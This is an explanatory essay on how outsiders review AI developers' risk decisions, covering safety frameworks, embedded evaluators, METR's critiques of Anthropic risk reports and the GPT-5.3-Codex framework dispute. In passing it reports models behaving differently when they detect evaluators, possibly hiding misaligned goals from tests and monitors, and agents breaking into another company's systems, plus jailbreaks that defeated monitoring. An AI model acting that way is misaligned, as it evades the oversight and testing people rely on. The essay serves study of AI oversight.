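# Standards of Review for AI Developers' Risk Judgments

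## Risk judgment calls and the outsiders who check them

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, decide for themselves whether a new model is too dangerous to release. Many of them have published the rules they plan to use, in documents generally called safety frameworks. A safety framework sets out which AI capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

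A safety framework is built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. One example is enough skill in biology to help a novice make a weapon. Safeguards are technical and organisational measures meant to keep the risk acceptable, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, tightening security around the files that contain it, and limiting who gets access. Anthropic published the first framework of this type in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes the framework's core promise as testing models for dangerous abilities and holding back any model that is too risky until sufficient protections are in place.

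A risk judgment is a decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. Tests inform the decision but rarely settle it, and the decision-makers work for the company that wants to sell the model.

### From test results to release

For a biological weapons threshold, for example, the developer's researchers pick tests, which might include questions about laboratory technique, longer tasks that require the model to plan a procedure, and a trial that compares novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. They run the tests, sometimes with outside specialists, and write up the results in a risk report, a written argument with evidence about how much risk the model poses. Senior staff or a committee then decide. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee with the power to delay a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that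 follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes committee member Zico Kolter saying that the committee twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data held up models many other times. Once the decision-makers are satisfied, the company releases the model with whatever safeguards they think it needs.

Judgment calls begin before testing does, because someone has to choose the tests and how much time to allow for them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

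A low test score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers prompted it badly, or that it recognised the test and behaved differently. The last explanation is plausible. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied only who the model was apparently talking to. The models tended to answer more cautiously when that person was an AI lab employee. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their visible reasoning that they have recognised the person, so a tester is less likely to notice.

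Even a clear test result requires a lot of extrapolation to reach the risk that the threshold covers. A model may be very good at answering questions about growing a virus, but a real attacker also needs materials, equipment, manual skill and months of uninterrupted work. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative outside the settings tested. How far to extrapolate from them is a matter of expert opinion.

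Finally, someone must decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Even if everyone agrees that the safeguards stop nearly all dangerous requests, that person must still weigh the harm the rest could do against the value of the release, and no test measures that trade-off.

### Three threshold decisions

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to get AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. The relevant threshold concerned helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed this threshold, but it could no longer rule that out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. It was more confident about the next level, saying it had "ruled out" that the model needed ASL-4. Obsolete objected that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the ASL-4 thresholds, and tests to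 give early warning of them, before it trained an ASL-3 model, and that the policy in force in 2025 only outlined the thresholds and had no detailed tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Whoever is right about the promise, Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4 without having published the detailed tests it had once planned for that purpose.

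On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported at the time. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a Critical model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. On 1 September, in a post called *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at that level, and it began a limited release two days later. Because the August statement said only that the evidence did not exclude a Critical rating, a reviewer of the September decision would want to know whether OpenAI had learned something decisive in the twenty-five days between or had simply chosen the cautious label.

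When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, it judged that the model had reached its CB-1 threshold, for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, for help with novel ones. An error about CB-1 would burden users with safeguards they did not need, whereas an error about CB-2 would mean that a model that can help someone design a new pathogen is in use without the protections meant for it. The CB-2 judgment is also harder to check. Nobody can try to build a novel weapon to see whether the model helps, so the evidence has to come from harmless stand-in tasks.

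### Facts, judgments and the standard of review

Some of a developer's claims about such a decision concern plain facts, such as whether its staff ran the test, whether they ran it on the version that went on sale or an earlier one, and whether the safeguards were switched off at the time. An outsider with the logs can answer these questions, and two competent outsiders should give the same answer. But two careful biologists can read the same logs and disagree about whether the result means that the model has reached CB-2, without either having made a mistake.

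*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes two tasks in its definition of an audit. The auditor verifies the company's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verification is hard mainly because the evidence is confidential. Evaluation is still hard after the company has opened its files, because the auditor must decide what to do about a judgment they would have made differently.

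A standard of review is a rule for how wrong, or how badly reasoned, a decision must be before a reviewer rejects it. For example, suppose a student appeals against a mark of 62 for an essay, and a second examiner would have given it 66. If the school's rule is that the second examiner marks the essay anew, the mark becomes 66. This is full reassessment, which lawyers call de novo review. If the rule is that a mark stands so long as a competent, careful examiner could have given it, the 62 stands, because examiners often differ by four marks. This is reasonableness review, and letting the 62 stand is called deference. If the first examiner never read the last page, the mark is overturned under either rule.

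Under full reassessment, a reviewer of Claude Opus 5.5 asks whether the model has reached CB-2. Under reasonableness review, the reviewer asks whether a careful developer with Anthropic's evidence could have concluded that it has not. The two standards can produce opposite verdicts on the same evidence, so the public learns little from hearing that a risk judgment "passed" unless it knows which question the reviewer asked.

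### Who the reviewers are

Invited evaluators currently do most of the outside checking. The developer asks a specialist organisation to test a model shortly before release, usually through an API, which lets the organisation send requests to the model and receive its answers remotely. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says the purpose is to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under this kind of arrangement in June 2026. METR (2026) reports that it received API access to the final model and to a version without the usual guardrails, a view of the model's raw reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before it was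 published.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. Evaluators who refuse the terms don't get the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators face these limits because the companies hold all the bargaining power.

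A statutory auditor is one that a company must hire by law, as a new Illinois statute requires of large developers. Regulators and other public bodies can in principle demand answers on their own authority, though the American government's vetting of models before release is voluntary. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for this vetting, so outsiders cannot tell what standard of review the government applies. Courts usually get involved last, when someone claims that harm or a breach of duty has already occurred. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general said 80 incidents showed a "loss of control".

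### Embedded assessments

The newest reviewers are embedded assessors, independent evaluators who typically work in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines the arrangement by the evaluators' access to internal systems, staff and documents, which is much like that of the developer's own risk assessors. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The case for doing the same in AI is that much of the risk now arises before release, when developers run their most capable models as agents on their own networks, and a tester with only API access cannot see how well the company monitors them.

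The first two trials of outside review were short. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, a small team from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that this team could not query the model involved and had to rely on unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

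On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company would take in evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" later that day. Critics whom Krywko interviewed doubted that people who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff would stay impartial; Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The danger is real, but keeping evaluators outside also has a known drawback. They can cover little in a brief visit, as the six days at OpenAI suggest.

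Anthropic acted first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator in mid-September, although Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may dispute those redactions in public as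 long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

METR is the only organization in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier scheme. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the bottom tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The specialist reviewer on the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds is therefore among those with the least freedom to speak, though Anthropic has said it will consider widening SecureBio's rights after the review. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compared its scheme with bank supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous, because bank examiners answer to the state and have a legal right to enter, whereas Anthropic invited METR.

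The first results from the top tier came out on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure of it. METR had employee-like access, which put it about as close to the judgment as Anthropic's own staff, but it faced the same ambiguity they did. Outside readers can't see most of this evidence, so they have to take METR's interpretation largely on trust.

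OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as its four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this was narrower than what METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than a reviewer's.

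The assessors still have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's team may talk freely only with staff OpenAI has approved beforehand. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although it may say when OpenAI has declined to attest. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

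The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four engagements checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is a more basic gap for anyone interested in risk judgments. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment of the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The closest thing to the missing check is a second assessment, of about eight weeks, that OpenAI and Transluce hope to run in early 2027. For that assessment, OpenAI would share information on how test results feed into its decisions to release a model.

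## How METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports

Before METR worked on site at Anthropic, it reviewed the company's risk judgments mostly by reading documents. It read two of Anthropic's reports on sabotage and one part of a broader risk report, along with some confidential material, and published a critique of each, in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. The May review is the most instructive because METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it.

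### Anthropic's argument

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered whether a model might automate research and development (R&D) in fields where very fast progress would be dangerous, such as weapons, energy or AI itself. It concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe in this way.

According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic reasoned roughly that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic used AI research, the field it understands best, as an "early proxy" for other fields. It assumed that a model would be able to automate AI research before it could automate, say, weapons research, so if Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, the other fields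 were not yet a concern.

Everything therefore depended on the claim about the entry-level researcher. Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, meaning they scored too high for the tests to measure the limits of their abilities. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its R&D threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". For Opus 4.6 it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

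The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could, within three months, become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (L4 at Anthropic). Respondents were to assume modest improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it carry out long tasks). Anthropic reported that no respondent believed the model met the threshold.

### METR's tests and grades

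METR puts each major claim in a risk report through three tests:

- **Adequacy of information:** has the developer explained its evidence clearly, or left ambiguities that it could easily remove by sharing more?
- **Analytical rigor:** does the reasoning support the claim, and is the developer realistic about how strong the evidence is?
- **Agreement with the claim:** does METR think there is strong evidence for the claim, whether in the report or elsewhere?

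Because the agreement test lets in evidence from elsewhere, METR can fault an argument and still endorse its conclusion.

METR also grades each objection as a minor, significant or critical issue. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, or part of one, but does not overturn the key conclusion. A critical issue is likely to affect the key conclusion. METR marks a claim "sufficient" on either of the first two tests if it has no objections on that test, or only minor ones. None of the three published reviews contains a critical issue.

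### The objections

The lowest probability that the survey offered was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance of crossing the threshold at 1% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Even if every respondent had chosen it, the survey would not have established that the probability was very low. METR graded this issue significant.

The result was not unanimous at first, either. Three of the sixteen said the replacement was likely and two said it was already possible, according to figures from Anthropic's system card quoted in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic contacted these five by direct message and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer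 in a conversation than on a form. But it had seen only summaries of the messages and had no reason to think the pressure was strong, so it called this a minor issue.

I would be a mistake to treat pressure as the only difficulty here.

Some of the eleven who chose the lowest option may also have misread the question. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so any changed answers could only make the result more reassuring.

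One of the five never directly answered the threshold question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) objected that this was a miscount, and that an accurate summary would have said fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR graded the miscount as significant, a harsher grade than it gave the follow-ups.

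METR also thought the survey's wording might nudge people towards understating the model. The title mentioned ASL-4, and the opening line told staff that their answers were a main input to ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR graded both the wording and the small sample as minor issues.

METR doubted that staff could have answered well even if the wording had been neutral. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had left it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a model guessed at the most it could do. METR also runs surveys, which METR (2026) calls a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, but Anthropic used its survey as the main evidence.

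Even a perfect survey would have left two more significant issues. Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought this claim was probably right but wanted evidence, such as a comparison of models' performance with that of human experts in several fields. Anthropic had also considered only full automation. AI progress could still speed up enormously if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans chose the direction. Asking whether models could replace a whole researcher would not reveal this.

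### Agreement without adequate evidence

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence to rely on. Its confidence came largely from its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and from the model's months in public use without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had privately shared further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found helpful but still not enough.

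METR's marks for individual claims show that it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but did not accept the argument for it. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating R&D and that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found significant issues with the rigor behind both claims. It marked itself "uncertain" about the step connecting them, that a model's inability to fully automate R&D is enough to make the risk low.

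METR graded each flaw by how much it threatened the conclusion, which outside evidence had already made fairly secure. METR said that without this evidence, it would have asked for much more information and graded some issues critical if Anthropic could not supply enough. The absence of a critical issue is therefore little evidence of how well Anthropic had reasoned in February. The same survey could earn worse grades if it were used to support a newer model with no record of public use. METR noted that its review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model.

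METR recommended adding a survey answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting staff write in any percentage. It also asked for a larger sample, neutral wording, and a description of how long participants had used the model and what access they had. It suggested that Anthropic also report measures other than surveys that might give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on AI research.

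### The two sabotage reviews

The earlier reviews concerned sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found the evidence in Anthropic's report rigorous enough overall to support that conclusion.

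METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, several of them about the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to keep such signs out of it. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies.

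The March 2026 review covered the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though with more reservations than before. It thought the model might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, which would make good behaviour in them less informative. It was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from those tests. Anthropic also told METR privately that one experiment, which tested whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. Afterwards, METR was slightly less worried about that skill and slightly more worried about undetected errors in the other experiments.

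The 16-person survey appeared in this report too, as the main evidence for the limits of the model's autonomy. METR did not think the survey would reliably catch worrying new capabilities, and said that better tests were still feasible. METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic did not have that record when it released the model.

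Over the three reviews, METR relied less on Anthropic's own argument and more on evidence from outside it. This may be partly because the May review dealt with a different risk. But the models were also becoming too capable for the tests that had once let Anthropic answer easily.

### The terms of the reviews

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Automated R&D by Opus 4.6 and less capable models |
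| Review began | 20 August 2025 | 11 February 2026 | 6 March 2026 |
| METR's final text | 28 October 2025 | 4 March 2026 | 27 April 2026 |
| Main confidential material | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, checklist answers | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Survey questions, details of the follow-ups, internal review, some monitoring results |
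| Changes during Anthropic's publication check | None | METR reworded one minor issue | None |

All three reviews took place under a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked each text before publication. In October 2025, the two sides informally understood that the check was meant to stop leaks and that Anthropic would not use it to approve conclusions about risk. For both 2026 reviews, METR disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic never used the veto, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if one was never published. Still, METR wrote its criticisms knowing that Anthropic could suppress them. METR said it wanted future checks to cover only redactions.

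METR showed Anthropic its drafts, and Anthropic revised its reports in response. In October 2025 the issues fell from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant, although some of the remaining issues were new. In March 2026 METR removed two significant and six minor issues after Anthropic's revisions. In May it published two versions of its review. The updated version leaves out the miscounted answer, because METR expected Anthropic to correct it. It also omits a minor complaint that Anthropic had dropped the word "modest" when describing the scaffolding improvements. METR rightly recommends the original, because anyone who read only the main text of the update would conclude that METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence.

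METR also judged Anthropic's redactions in the sabotage reports. It found all five in the March report reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. The R&D section contained no redactions, but it relied heavily on unpublished material, including the survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published that material.

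### External review in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic wrote external review into its rules while these pilots were running. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, says the company will work towards regular public reviews of its risk reports. The policy requires a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that a public reader could not meaningfully assess the conclusions.

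A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated R&D. METR was examining that judgment in May. Because Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, the policy did not require the review. Under this rule, a developer that wrongly decides its model is below the threshold would also exempt itself from the review most likely to expose the mistake.

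Version 3.2, from 29 April, partly closed the gap. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps both powers. Reviewers must have expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities, including how such tests can mislead. They must have reason to be candid, so their revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

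Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust getting it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, have normally approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing reviews before the board and the Trust see the report. The 30 days may also be tight, since METR took 52 days from receiving the confidential material to finish reviewing the R&D section alone.

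Under the policy, reviewers should cover adequacy of information, analytical rigor, areas of disagreement and ways to reduce risk. They must also say whether the redactions are justified, balance Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and matter to any disagreement. METR had already used these headings in October 2025. The policy gives reviewers more freedom to publish than METR's terms did. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. METR began its R&D review ten days after that rule took effect, but Anthropic still held a veto over publication. This did not breach the policy, because the review was a voluntary pilot, but it means that the published reviews do not show how the policy's terms work in practice.

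### Later assessments in 2026

METR also tried a different approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI itself, instead of commenting on a case the developer had written. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed, but METR (2026) says they had no editorial control. This approach avoids the veto and lets the reviewer choose the questions.

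Anthropic published its next risk report in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), the company kept its estimate of the risk from automated R&D at "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The Trust had not used its new power to request an external review when thezvi urged it to do so next time in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

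In the August report's section on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic admitted a serious gap in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, which roughly 50,000 people could access. METR had not reviewed the chemical and biological sections of the February report. Reading them might not have revealed the gap, because Anthropic had not yet noticed it. A reviewer would have had to inspect the systems to find it.

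## Choosing how closely to review a decision

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found that Anthropic had not shown this. A reviewer who had to answer pass or fail could have defended either, because the right answer depends on the standard of review. A reviewer should choose the standard before reading the file, since afterwards it is tempting to pick whichever one gives the verdict that already feels right.

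One standard may not be enough, because a risk judgment usually combines findings of fact, interpretations of the safety framework, predictions about what a model could do, and choices about how much risk is tolerable. A reviewer has more reason to defer on some of these than on others. A dispute about an OpenAI model in February 2026 involved all four.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cyberattack, the level below Critical. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had left out a safeguard that the company's own framework required at that level. The claim could have legal consequences, as *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains. SB 53, a California law in force since January, requires large developers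 to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Fines could run into millions of dollars. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

This safeguard protects against a misaligned model, one that deceives its developers or works against them, while the company's own staff use it on a large scale. OpenAI replied that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the safeguard only if the model also has long-range autonomy. The framework defines that as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, enough to complete something like a cyberattack, without a human directing it. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

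Some of the relevant claims are factual, and a reviewer who has the logs should simply check them. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, where a pass meant at least one success in 16 attempts. It also discloses that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use ran after the event, so it could not stop a harmful action in progress.

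Courts tend to review findings of fact less closely than questions of law. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the leading Canadian case on standards of review, a judge hearing a statutory appeal decides questions of law afresh but overturns a finding of fact only for "palpable and overriding error", roughly an obvious mistake that affects the result. The usual justification for deferring on facts is that the first decision-maker heard the witnesses and the appeal judge has only a transcript. That justification doesn't apply to an assessor with full logs, who has seen what the developer saw. An assessor with only the developer's summary is in the appeal judge's position and should tell readers which facts are taken on trust.

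OpenAI had to predict from thin evidence whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the proxy results. But OpenAI also wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and an American government testing centre found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project added that an older, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

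Some evidence also supported OpenAI's judgment. The model failed two of the hardest simulated attacks, and it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one test suite run by Irregular, an outside security lab. Competent people could have reached either conclusion, which is the usual reason for some deference. But a reviewer can fairly demand that OpenAI address the contrary evidence. OpenAI reports that evidence in one part of the system card, states in another that there is no evidence of long-range autonomy, and never fully connects the two. It may have thought that "improved" autonomy still fell far short of what an attack would require. If so, it could have explained why in a paragraph.

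OpenAI also had to decide how much remaining risk to accept. Red-teamers, who simulate attacks, spent 1,375 hours on one of its monitoring systems and found six universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a safeguard across many forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours, which succeeded on 78% of the requests in a test set when allowed up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because it thought such jailbreaks would be hard to discover and expected to detect the people who used them.

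The ten-hour result casts some doubt on the claim about difficulty, although the institute's testers are more skilled than most attackers. How often real attackers will succeed is a question for experts, but running a good cyber team gives a company no special authority to decide how much of that risk the public should bear.

### Who decides what a framework means

The two sides mainly disagreed about words, and American courts have a developed doctrine for a similar problem. When someone challenges how an agency reads its own rule, the court must decide whether the agency's reading settles the matter. *Kisor v. Wilkie*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2019, concerned the word "relevant" in a Department of Veterans Affairs rule. James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, had sought disability benefits since 1982. The department read the rule to mean that additional service records were "relevant"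 only if they countered its reason for having refused him benefits. A lower court found the word ambiguous and deferred to the department's reading.

The Supreme Court voted five to four to keep the doctrine but narrowed it. A judge must first examine the rule's text, structure, history and purpose, and may consider deferring to the agency only if real ambiguity remains. Courthouse News Service quotes Justice Elena Kagan as insisting that the rule be "genuinely ambiguous" and adding that "we mean it". Even then, the agency's reading must be reasonable. According to LexPlug's case brief *Kisor v. Wilkie*, the reading must also be authoritative, draw on the agency's expertise, and reflect its "fair and considered judgment".

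A reviewer could apply the same steps to OpenAI's reading. In the framework's main table, the safeguards column for High cyber capability requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no qualification. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears only in the column describing the risk. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

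The framework's structure supports OpenAI's position more than its text does. Staff choose safeguards by first working out how a harm could plausibly happen, and the risk column suggests that this harm requires autonomy. A separate table calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report when a model combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any tracked category. If High cyber capability were enough on its own, that entry would be redundant for cyber, though it would still matter for biology and AI self-improvement.

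Another part of OpenAI's document supports the opposite reading, that the safeguards requirement applies even if a model lacks autonomy. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a developer can make to show that its protection against a misaligned model is adequate. On this reading, OpenAI could have argued that GPT-5.3-Codex was safe because it lacked autonomy, but it would have had to make that argument in a safeguards report, with evidence, for the Safety Advisory Group to assess.

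Still, the ambiguity seems real. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong forum post written before the dispute, concluded that High cyber capability "probably" triggers the misalignment safeguards and called the role of long-range autonomy unclear. Its author thought OpenAI very untrustworthy on safety, so sympathy for the company probably doesn't explain the post's uncertainty.

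OpenAI's reading is also official and within reasonable bounds. It is weakest on "fair and considered judgment". In the system card for the model whose release raised the issue, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, though the framework had been public since April 2025. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. *Kisor* gives that complaint some force, because an interpretation deserves little weight if it first appears when the interpreter needs it.

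Reviewers also have less reason to defer to a company than to an agency, because Congress gives agencies the job of running a programme, while OpenAI wrote a promise about its own conduct. In contract law, which may be the closer comparison, courts often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. Even the framework gives the Safety Advisory Group final authority over ambiguities only when they concern whether a model is covered. So a reviewer should interpret a framework independently and treat the developer's view as one argument among others. On that reading, the critics probably have the better case, though OpenAI owed a report that it might have been able to justify. That report would have been hard to write, because OpenAI conceded that its after-the-event monitoring was not adequate for one, so the case would have depended heavily on its autonomy proxies.

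The wording of the Critical threshold raised a similar problem in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes several specialists who thought the models had reached that level. The framework then requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed that the models met the threshold on a plain reading, but noted that OpenAI could argue otherwise. The definition requires exploits of previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the agents may not have used the most severe kind.

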